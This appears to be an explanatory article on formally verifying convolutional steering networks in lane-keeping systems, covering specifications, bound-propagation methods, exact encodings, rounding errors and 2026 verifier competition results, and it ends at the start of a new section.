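# Formal verification of convolutional neural networks in lane-keeping systems: what can be proved about steering outputs

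## Lane-keeping networks and what a proof about steering says

A lane-keeping system steers a car so that it stays between the markings of its lane. In many such systems, a convolutional neural network takes images from a single forward-facing camera and returns either a steering command or an estimate of the car's position in the lane, from which a short piece of ordinary code computes the steering. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Developers then judge the network mostly by letting it steer, on roads or in a simulator, and counting the failures.

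Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network's steering output stays within stated limits for every image in a precisely defined set, including images that nobody has ever fed to the network. The technique has already been used on conventional software. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) mentions machine-checked proofs for a C compiler and an operating-system kernel. Those proofs deal with explicit program logic, but a steering network has only layers of arithmetic, so a proof about it has to establish which outputs the arithmetic can produce, given the network's weights and the set of images.

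### From image to steering

A common test subject is DAVE-2, a network that maps pixels directly to steering. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it at NVIDIA on images from about 72 hours of human driving, each paired with the driver's steering at that moment. The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r is infinite on a straight road while 1/r passes smoothly through zero. Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the lane, so the team also shifted and rotated images to imitate a badly placed car. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds, which is the closest thing DAVE-2 has to a definition of correct steering.

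The network has a fixed normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, which lead to a single output number. Some later authors also count the output as a layer, so *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) lists five convolutional and four fully connected layers, with over 80,000 neurons, for essentially the same design.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant. The layer uses the same kernel at every position, so DAVE-2 has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 parameters. Its first three convolutional layers use 5 × 5 kernels that move two pixels at a time, so each layer roughly halves the height and width of its input. The last two use 3 × 3 kernels that move one pixel at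 a time. In a fully connected layer, by contrast, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs.

In most networks that researchers have verified, each of these sums then passes through a ReLU, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) define in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* as the larger of zero and the input. Convolutions and weighted sums are linear, so the ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to reason about. But 80,000 neurons with two states each allow up to 2 to the power 80,000 combinations, too many to check one by one.

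NVIDIA later renamed the system PilotNet. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) located the parts of the image that most influenced the output, such as lane markings and parked cars, and shifted only those parts sideways. Over a sample of 200 images, the steering changed almost linearly with the shift. By 2020 the group had stopped using steering angles as the output. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain that a steering angle does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the vehicle's dynamics, the road surface and its sideways slope. Their newer network outputs a trajectory for a separate controller to follow. Verification researchers who refer to DAVE-2 or a PilotNet-class network, though, generally mean the 2016 layout.

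The alternative design uses a network to estimate the car's position in the lane and a separate formula to compute the steering. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 12 hours of driving in a video game to estimate 13 quantities, including the car's angle to the road and its distances to the lane markings. A one-line formula then computes the steering from the angle and the distance to the lane centre. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) study a similar system, in which a lane-detection network called LaneNet supplies the position and a standard steering law computes the steering.

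The split design has one clear advantage for verification because its outputs can be checked against a fact, such as whether the car was 40 cm left of centre when the camera took the picture. Steering has no single correct value, since, as Chen and colleagues point out, different drivers may do quite different things given nearly the same view.

### How steering moves the car

Two numbers describe a car's position and heading relative to a straight lane. The lateral offset d is the sideways distance from the centre of the lane to the centre of the car. The heading error ψ is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. Both are positive to the left here, as is the steering angle δ of the front wheels.

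The link from steering to position is usually the kinematic bicycle model. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that no wheel slips. With speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), the equations for a straight lane are short:

rate of change of d = v sin ψ

rate of change of ψ = (v / L) tan δ

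Steering therefore changes the offset indirectly, by turning the car so that it drifts sideways. The model also relates DAVE-2's output, 1/r, to the wheel angle δ, because a car on a circle of radius r has 1/r = tan δ / L.

Ghalan and colleagues use the model to calculate how large a steering error can be before the car leaves its lane. Their simulated car is 2.164 m wide in a 3.5 m lane, which leaves 0.668 m on either side when the car is centred. After T seconds, a small constant steering error e, in radians, produces a heading error of v·e·T / L and a sideways displacement of v²·e·T² / 2L. At a speed v of 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and with a wheelbase L of 3.005 m, an error of about 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds uses up the whole margin. Because the displacement grows with the square of the speed, the limit for the same car and duration at 40 mph is only about 0.2 degrees.

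Those are angles at the front wheels, and it matters whether a paper reports angles there or at the steering wheel. On the Nissan Leaf that Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026) measured for *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, the steering wheel turns 17.3 degrees for each degree at the front wheels. A tolerance of ten degrees at the steering wheel is therefore about 0.6 degrees at the front wheels.

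The same measurements show where the bicycle model becomes unreliable. Aertssen and colleagues started the model from the car's measured state and let it predict the next five seconds. In steady cornering, the predicted position was off to the side by an average of 0.38 m at a sideways acceleration of about 1.5 m/s², 1.20 m at 4 m/s² and 2.88 m at 6 m/s². The error grows because real tyres slip and the car runs wider than the geometry predicts. A car doing 20 mph round a bend of 23 m radius reaches about 3.5 m/s². A lane-keeping controller would not accumulate these errors in full, because it gets many new images in five seconds and can correct its steering. Still, the errors at 4 and 6 m/s² are larger than the 0.668 m margin in the lane, and a proof that uses the kinematic model assumes that the tyres don't slip.

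### The general claim, and how it differs from a test

Nearly every result in this field has one form. Write f for the network, X for a set of images and A for a set of acceptable outputs. The claim is:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in A

The property to prove is that the network f gives an output in the set A for every input in the set X. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn this into an optimisation problem. If the output is a single steering number and A is an interval, it is enough to find the smallest and largest values of f on X and check that both lie in A. Together, X and A form the specification, which researchers store in a standard text format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) explains that the specification is kept separate from the network file so that verification can run on the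 same model that a developer deploys.

In the textbook definition, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a verifier returns "true", or "false" with a counterexample, an image in X whose output falls outside A. In practice, a verifier may reach neither answer, and the experiments in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* also allow "unknown" and "out of resources". Many algorithms compute an interval that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. If that interval extends outside A, it doesn't show whether the property holds.

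Testing shows only how a network behaves on the images chosen for the test. Bojarski and colleagues tested DAVE-2 this way, first in a simulator, on about three hours of recorded driving, or roughly 324,000 images at the system's 30 frames per second. The simulator called for a virtual human to intervene whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. On the road, DAVE-2 then steered for about 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey and covered ten miles of a divided highway with no intervention.

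The version of DAVE-2 in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* takes colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 brightness values. If each value can change by at most two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a single photograph has up to 5 to the power 30,000 possible variants, a number with about 21,000 digits. A proof covers all of them at once, while testing can check only a tiny fraction.

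A proof covers every input in X but none outside it, and it concerns only the function f. Ten miles of highway driving is a small sample, but it tests the real camera, tyres and road together, which a proof about f does not. Bojarski and colleagues evidently did not think the driving was sufficient evidence, since their list of remaining work includes finding ways to verify the network's robustness.

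### Three kinds of specification

The meaning of a proof about steering depends on the choice of X and A. In the literature, these choices fall into three groups: stability, correctness and direction.

Stability means that the output stays close to its value on a reference image x₀:

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ τ for every x within distance ε of x₀

Here τ is the steering tolerance and ε limits how much the pixel values may change. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula under its usual name, robustness. X can also cover changes other than pixel noise. For example, Ghalan and colleagues take a clear view of the road as the reference x₀ and let X range from that view to a foggy or dark one from the same spot.

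Stability is easy to specify because it requires no knowledge of the road. For the same reason, a stable output can still be wrong, as Yang and Rinard (2019) point out in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*. For example, a network that returns "straight ahead" for every image satisfies every stability specification with τ = 0, but it would steer off the road at a bend.

Correctness compares the output with what the car's true pose, its position and direction, requires. To write it for a steering network one needs a rule that says how much steering a pose calls for. The simplest is a proportional law:

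c(d, ψ) = −(k₁d + k₂ψ)

The further left the car is, or the further left it points, the more the law steers right. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use exactly this form, with k₁ = 0.74 and k₂ = 0.44, for an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A car would need other gains, but the numbers serve for an example. Correctness then reads:

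|f(x) − c(d, ψ)| ≤ τ for every pose (d, ψ) in a chosen range, and every image x that the camera can take from that pose

With the offset in metres and the angles in degrees, the law gives a steering angle of −0.296 degrees, a slight turn to the right, for a vehicle 0.4 m left of centre and parallel to the lane. With a tolerance of 0.2 degrees, any output between −0.496 and −0.096 degrees is acceptable. An offset therefore implies a range of acceptable steering angles, and a verifier has to show that the network's outputs stay inside it.

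But a proof has to cover a range of offsets, which narrows the band. Between 0.3 m and 0.5 m, the required steering runs from −0.222 to −0.370 degrees. An output that suits all of these offsets must lie between −0.422 and −0.170 degrees, a band of about 0.25 degrees, compared with 0.4 for a single offset. If the range of offsets is wide enough, no output suits them all. This is one reason proofs of correctness divide the road into many small groups of poses and treat each group separately.

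For the split design, the same idea applies to the estimates. The estimated offset must lie within some distance of the true offset, and the estimated heading error within some angle of the true one. If those errors are at most e₁ and e₂, the proportional law's steering output is off by at most k₁e₁ + k₂e₂. With the taxiing gains, an error of 10 cm in offset contributes 0.07 degrees and an error of one degree in heading contributes 0.44 degrees, so a network that estimates offset well would still steer badly if it estimated heading badly.

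Direction is the weakest of the three requirements and the closest to how people talk about driving. Beyond some offset d₀, the steering must point back to the centre:

f(x) < 0 for every image x taken with the car at least d₀ to the left

Parameshwaran and Wang use a version for bends, in which every image from a set of left turns must produce left steering. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives a looser version, in which the network's output must never indicate steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

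A direction specification constrains only which way the network steers, so a hundredth of a degree to the right satisfies it and so does full right lock. A carelessly written one can also forbid good driving. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example, 0.4 m left of centre, already points one degree to the right and is on its way back. The proportional law then gives +0.144 degrees, a slight left steer to straighten up. With these gains, the sign flips once the vehicle points more than about 0.67 degrees towards the centre. The specification therefore needs a condition on heading as well as offset. On a bend it also needs one on curvature, since by the bicycle model a car with a 3 m wheelbase must hold about 3.4 degrees of steering to follow a curve of 50 m radius, far more than any of the corrections above.

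Some specifications fall between stability and correctness. The properties in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* allow each pixel value to change by at most two and require the steering to stay within ten degrees of the angle recorded in the dataset, rather than of the network's output on the original image. This is close to a correctness requirement, but it covers only small changes to one image for which a human driver supplied the angle. Stability and correctness results can also be combined. If a network is within 0.1 degrees of the correct steering angle on a clear image, and fog provably changes its output by no more than 0.2 degrees, then it is within 0.3 degrees of the correct angle in that fog, because the car's position, and therefore the correct angle, is the same.

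### Why correctness is hard to write down

The difficult part of the correctness formula is the phrase "every image x that the camera can take from that pose". A verifier needs X as a set of pixel values, and no formula over pixels expresses "the car is 40 cm left of centre". The same 40 cm offset produces different pixel values at noon, at dusk, on patched concrete, or when a lorry hides the left-hand line. Hsieh and colleagues observe that a lane is hard to specify through thresholds on pixel intensity, even though the requirement that the car stay inside the lane is clear. Katz and colleagues had the same problem with runway images, because they would have had to define in pixel space all the images that look like a runway. If somebody could write that definition, and with it the formula for the true offset, there would be little need for a network. Yang and Rinard make the same point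 when they say that the network's purpose is to approximate a function that is otherwise not available from the image alone.

Making X enormous does not avoid the problem. If every pixel can take any value between black and white, X contains every photograph from every road, including some that call for steering left and others that call for steering right. The only A that suits them all is the full steering range, which makes the claim empty. If A is narrower, the verifier will find a counterexample. Cheng and colleagues report that this always happened, and that experts rejected the counterexample images because they were so far from anything a camera records, such as pictures with no texture at all.

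Using a smaller box around a real photograph does not solve the problem, because distance between pixels is a poor measure of difference between scenes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the example of a handwritten digit, where a brightened copy that anyone would read as the same digit lay at a distance of 17.16 from the original, while a copy spoiled by random noise lay at 16.02. Any box wide enough to include the harmless change also includes the noise. Ghalan and colleagues raise the same objection for driving, where a box large enough to reach from a daytime view to a night-time one is full of images that no camera can form. A sideways shift is even worse. When a white line moves a few pixels to the right, some pixels change from dark asphalt to bright paint, which is most of the available scale, so a uniform box that covers the shift lets every other pixel vary almost freely.

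Cordeiro and colleagues state that for most tasks there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) says that there is no established method for modelling the range of real-world images. Every proof about a lane-keeping network therefore has to define its set of images in some other way. One option is to cover small changes to existing photographs. Another is to generate the images from the pose, as Yang and Rinard do for an idealised road, but the proof is then only as reliable as the model that generates them.

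## How the range of a steering output is computed

Several methods can find the smallest and largest steering outputs on a set of images, or an interval that contains them. Tighter intervals generally take longer to compute. A network with two pixels and two neurons is small enough to demonstrate every method by hand.

### A two-pixel steering network

Let x1 and x2 be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes:

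t = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(t)

h2 = ReLU(t + 0.1)

y = h2 − h1

The first line is a convolution with the kernel (1, −1), which measures how much brighter the left pixel is than the right one. Such a difference occurs at the edge of a lane marking. The output y is the steering angle as a fraction of full lock. Both pixels are 0.5 in the reference photograph, and each may change by up to 0.1, so each lies in [0.4, 0.6].

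Because y depends only on t, its true range is easy to find. Below t = −0.1, both neurons output zero and y = 0. Between −0.1 and 0, only h2 is positive, and y rises from 0 to 0.1. Above 0, both neurons are positive and y stays at 0.1. The true range is therefore [0, 0.1]. This shortcut does not work in a real network, because thousands of pixels feed thousands of neurons.

### Interval propagation

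The fastest method pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. Yang and Rinard, in *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, a set of lecture slides, give the rule for a weighted sum. For the lower limit, take the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. For the upper limit, do the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. In the example:

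t lies in [0.4 − 0.6, 0.6 − 0.4] = [−0.2, 0.2]

t + 0.1 lies in [−0.1, 0.3]

h1 lies in [0, 0.2] and h2 lies in [0, 0.3]

y lies in [0 − 0.2, 0.3 − 0] = [−0.2, 0.3]

The result is correct but five times as wide as the true range. The output could reach −0.2 only if h1 were 0.2 and h2 were 0, which would require t to be both 0.2 and below −0.1. The interval is too wide because the method bounds each neuron separately, without tracking that both depend on the same t. In a deep network the excess width compounds at every layer, and the final interval is often too wide to be useful. The method's advantage is speed, since it needs only a few matrix operations per layer.

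### Linear relaxation

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, keeps track of the shared dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and z is known to lie between l and u. If l is at least zero, then h = z throughout. If u is at most zero, then h = 0 throughout. A neuron in either situation is stable and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

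h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

h ≥ αz, for any chosen slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from zero at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line can be any of a family of lines through the origin. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that each of these is as tight as a single line can be, so none is best for every purpose.

For h1, the limits l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 give the upper line 0.5t + 0.1. For h2, whose input is t + 0.1, the limits −0.1 and 0.3 give 0.75t + 0.15. A lower slope of 1 leaves the least area between the two lines whenever u is larger than −l. This is true for h2, but for h1 all slopes leave the same area. With a slope of 1 for both, the lower lines are t for h1 and t + 0.1 for h2.

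CROWN then works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron with one of its lines. The sign of the weight decides which. In an upper bound on y, h2 has a positive weight and takes its upper line, while h1 has a negative weight and takes its lower line:

y ≤ (0.75t + 0.15) − t = −0.25t + 0.15, which is at most 0.2, at t = −0.2

y ≥ (t + 0.1) − (0.5t + 0.1) = 0.5t, which is at least −0.1, at t = −0.2

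So y lies in [−0.1, 0.2], a range of 0.3, compared with 0.5 using intervals. The upper bound is now a linear function of the pixels, −0.25x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.15. Its maximum over a box is its value at the centre plus the permitted change per pixel times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

For the first layer, interval arithmetic gives limits l and u that are exact enough. For deeper layers, a verifier can compute the limits by treating each neuron's input as if it were the network's output and running the same backward pass.

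An older method called Fast-Lin made the lower line parallel to the upper one. On the example it gives [−0.075, 0.2], which is slightly better than the range from slopes of 1. Zhang and colleagues let the slope vary from neuron to neuron and certified pixel changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, but no simple rule for choosing the slopes is best in every case.

### Why a convolution costs no precision

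The last step of the calculation replaced t with x1 − x2, an exact substitution that required no inequality. The same is true of any convolution, because a weighted sum plus a constant is an affine map, and substituting an affine expression into a linear bound gives another linear bound without loosening it.

Linear relaxation therefore loses precision only at the nonlinear steps, which in DAVE-2 are the ReLUs. Interval propagation also loses precision at affine layers, as in the example, where the subtraction h2 − h1 caused the loss. Unlike convolutions, some common layers lose precision under linear relaxation. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch, needs its own bounding lines. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids layer normalisation because it divides by a quantity computed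 from the input, and verifiers bound that division loosely.

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that many verifiers convert a convolution into an equivalent fully connected layer, losing the convolution's compactness. They cut the connections into some neurons and let those neurons take any value within their computed limits. The resulting smaller network can produce every output the original can. If the property fails on the smaller network but not on the original, the method restores some connections and tries again. It cut the running time of an existing verifier, Marabou, by 15.7% on average.

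### Optimised slopes

The lower slopes are free choices, and every choice gives a valid bound. A verifier can therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest result. With slope α1 for h1 and α2 for h2, the two bounds in the example become:

y ≤ (0.75 − α1)t + 0.15

y ≥ (α2 − 0.5)t − 0.1(1 − α2)

Setting α1 = 0.75 in the first expression cancels t and leaves an upper bound of 0.15. Setting α2 = 0.5 in the second cancels t and leaves a lower bound of −0.05, so the computed range is [−0.05, 0.15]. The best slopes here lie between 0 and 1, and the upper and lower bounds on steering may require different slopes for the same neuron.

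This is the idea behind α-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks, and tunes the limits of the inner layers together with those of the output. The interval is valid whenever the search stops, although a poor search leaves it wide.

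In the example, adjusting the slopes of the lower lines cannot tighten the interval beyond [−0.05, 0.15]. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, form a triangle around each ReLU, and [−0.05, 0.15] is the tightest interval a method can get if it constrains each neuron only to its own triangle. To get a tighter interval, a verifier has to divide the problem into smaller ones.

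### Splitting with branch and bound

Cut the example at t = 0, where h1 switches on.

If t ≥ 0, then h1 = t. The input of h2 is at least 0.1, so h2 = t + 0.1. Both neurons are stable, and y = (t + 0.1) − t = 0.1 exactly.

If t ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2. The input of h2 lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so h2 is still unstable. Its upper line, 0.5t + 0.1, has a maximum of 0.1 at t = 0, and its lower line, with slope 0, gives a lower bound of 0. So y lies in [0, 0.1].

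Combining the ranges from the two halves gives [0, 0.1], which is the true range, even though one neuron in one half remained unstable. A verifier seldom has to resolve every neuron.

Branch and bound repeatedly bounds a piece of the problem, sets the piece aside if the bound satisfies the specification, and otherwise splits it in two. It stops when no pieces remain or when it finds an image that violates the specification.

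There is a complication in the second half. The condition t ≤ 0 leaves a triangle of pixel pairs, whereas the closed-form maximum works on a box. Taken over the whole box, the upper line 0.5t + 0.1 would reach 0.2. β-CROWN gets round this with a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero upwards. Wherever t ≤ 0, the term −βt is zero or positive, so adding it keeps the bound valid:

y ≤ 0.5t + 0.1 − βt

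With β = 0.5 the terms in t cancel and the bound is 0.1 over the entire box. The verifier tunes β along with the slopes, so a split takes little more computation than another round of bound propagation. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading tool also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that link several neurons at once.

The alternative is to split the inputs. Halving both pixel ranges produces four smaller squares, and linear relaxation with well-chosen slopes is exact on each. But halving the range of each of the 30,000 brightness values in a 100 by 100 colour image would produce 2 to the power 30,000 boxes. Input splitting therefore suits sets with few free dimensions, while neuron splitting is the better choice when every pixel can vary.

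### Exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Yang and Rinard give the encoding of an unstable ReLU, with one binary variable a that records whether the neuron is on:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable, and convolutions and fully connected layers become ordinary linear equations. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also encode max-pooling, using two binary variables to select the largest of four values.

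For the example, the constraints are h1 ≤ 0.2·a1 and h1 ≤ t + 0.2(1 − a1) for the first neuron, and h2 ≤ 0.3·a2 and h2 ≤ t + 0.1 + 0.1(1 − a2) for the second, together with the conditions that neither output is negative or below its input. Two binary variables allow four combinations:

| a1 | a2 | Possible t | Steering y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 to −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 to 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
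| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | impossible |

The solver finds a maximum of 0.1 and a minimum of 0, with no approximation.

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the exact encoding's two upper constraints on h combine into h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. A MILP solver starts from such relaxed problems and then branches on the binary variables, so it too uses branch and bound. Its speed depends heavily on how many binary variables there are and how tight l and u are, so Yang and Rinard recommend computing these limits with intervals first and using slower, tighter methods only for neurons that still look unstable.

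### Verified, falsified and unknown

A method is sound if its interval always contains every possible output. All the methods above are sound in exact arithmetic. A method is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. MILP is complete for ReLU networks, and so is branch and bound if it can keep splitting until every neuron is stable. Interval propagation and CROWN without splitting are incomplete.

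For a classifier, the verifier has to show that the correct class outscores each rival. Steering needs just two bounds, one on each side. In the reference photograph t = 0 and the steering is 0.1, so a stability specification with tolerance τ requires y to stay between 0.1 − τ and 0.1 + τ. The answers depend on the method:

| Tolerance τ | Permitted y | Intervals | Slopes of 1 | Optimised slopes | One split |
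|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | −0.12 to 0.32 | unknown | verified | verified | verified |
| 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.26 | unknown | unknown | verified | verified |
| 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.22 | unknown | unknown | unknown | verified |

"Verified" means the computed interval lies inside the permitted one, and "unknown" means it extends beyond it. With τ = 0.12 and slopes of 1, the lower bound of −0.1 occurs at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.6. The actual network returns 0 for those pixels, which is allowed. Ostrovsky and colleagues call such an input a spurious counterexample.

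A verifier can report "falsified" only if it has found an actual input that violates the property. If τ is 0.05, the steering must stay above 0.05, and the same two pixel values are now a counterexample. Before attempting a proof, verifiers usually search for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards the worst output while staying inside the input set.

Steering has an advantage over classification because the computed interval is informative even when the verdict is "unknown". The bounds computed with optimised slopes do not verify τ = 0.12, but they prove that the output never falls below −0.05. A search for bad images finds one with an output of 0, so the true minimum lies between −0.05 and 0, and an engineer can judge whether that gap matters.

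### What makes a proof expensive

The number of unstable neurons matters most. With k of them, there are up to 2 to the power k on-off combinations, and in the worst case an exact method may have to examine a large share of them. No known algorithm avoids this, because the verification problem is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates why by turning logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each network can reach a certain output exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true, which no known method can do.

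The worst-case running time is a poor guide to how long a typical network takes to verify. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2018 that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours to answer one query on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems on networks of that family, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The width of the input set largely determines how many neurons are unstable. If the two pixels vary by only 0.01 instead of 0.1, t lies in [−0.02, 0.02], the input of h2 stays between 0.08 and 0.12, and only h1 is unstable. Linear relaxation with suitable slopes now gives the exact range, [0.08, 0.1], without splitting. This is why published proofs often concern very small changes to an image.

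The closed-form bound multiplies the permitted change by the sum of the absolute coefficients over all pixels, so 30,000 pixels that each have a tiny influence can together produce a wide interval. If one number controls the whole image, as in the fog study by Ghalan and colleagues, the verifier can split that number's range into pieces. In that study, splitting the range into 16 pieces helped more than using optimised slopes.

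Depth loosens the bounds because the looseness of each layer's limits l and u carries over into later layers, where it produces more unstable neurons with bigger triangles. Ghalan and colleagues measured bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider for deeper networks than for shallower, wider ones with the same number of neurons. A developer who wants a verifiable steering network should therefore prefer width to depth, contrary to the usual practice of adding layers.

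### Rounding errors

The arguments above treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision (the 32-bit format) and 1 in double precision. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting first would give 1 in both.

A bound proved in exact arithmetic can be false for the program that would run in the car, because that program rounds. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) and the output is h − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic the output equals x, so for x in [0.4, 0.6] a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.4. In single precision, x + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴, so the output is 0 for every x in that range.

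Rounding in the verifier's own calculations may make a computed interval slightly too narrow. A verifier can protect against this by always rounding outwards, and Ladner and colleagues list one competitor, PyRAT, that maintains floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. These protections do not account for rounding in the deployed network on the car's hardware. *TAO* (2025) lists differences in the order of summation, in how software merges operations and in scheduling as reasons why the same network can give different results from run to run.

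For steering, rounding errors are probably a modest danger unless the verified bound is very close to the limit, because they would have to exceed the margin between the two to invalidate the proof. Ordinary trained networks seldom contain constants as extreme as 2²⁴, and their rounding errors are usually far smaller than a tolerance of a tenth of a degree. But this is an engineering judgement about typical networks, and a formal guarantee also needs a bound on the rounding error.

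The competition had the same problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could get credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set. If its output meets the violation condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

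### The leading verifiers in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared general-purpose verifiers every year since 2020, using the same problems and equally priced hardware. In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 sets of problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN, which combines the slope optimisation and splitting described above, came first with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It also uses MILP, but only for smaller networks. Vibecheck, which combines similar techniques, came second with 2,279 points. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with about 1,800 and 1,700 points. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search.

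The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the image problems, and on two sets with few inputs, give an idea of the scale:

| Problem set | Parameters | Free inputs | Proved | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor objects under camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
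| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a property depends on both the network and the input set, so parameter count alone predicts little. VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, is more than 500 times the size of DAVE-2, but that doesn't mean a given DAVE-2 property is easy to verify. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only one pixel, and the camera-movement problems cover shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The two photograph sets are biased towards harder problems, because their designers removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify.

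Training also affects how easily a network can be verified. For six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on only 5% of 60,000 problems. But this training lowers accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255 correctly identified only about 57% of unaltered photographs, compared with about 84% for those trained for 2/255.

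The competition also shows that verifiers contain bugs. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the judges marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. These counts probably miss some errors, since the judges can reject a false "verified" only when somebody produces a counterexample. ACT reported all 200 problems in a vision-transformer set as verified, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, but the set's designers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

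A more reliable check would be for each verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can inspect. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, a developer who relies on a verified steering bound also relies on the verifier's code, so it is sensible to run a second, independently written tool on the same problem.

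## DAVE-2: steering bounds under small changes to every pixel

The first proofs about steering networks used pixel boxes. A pixel box is the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a few brightness steps in each pixel.

### A smaller DAVE, and some real failures

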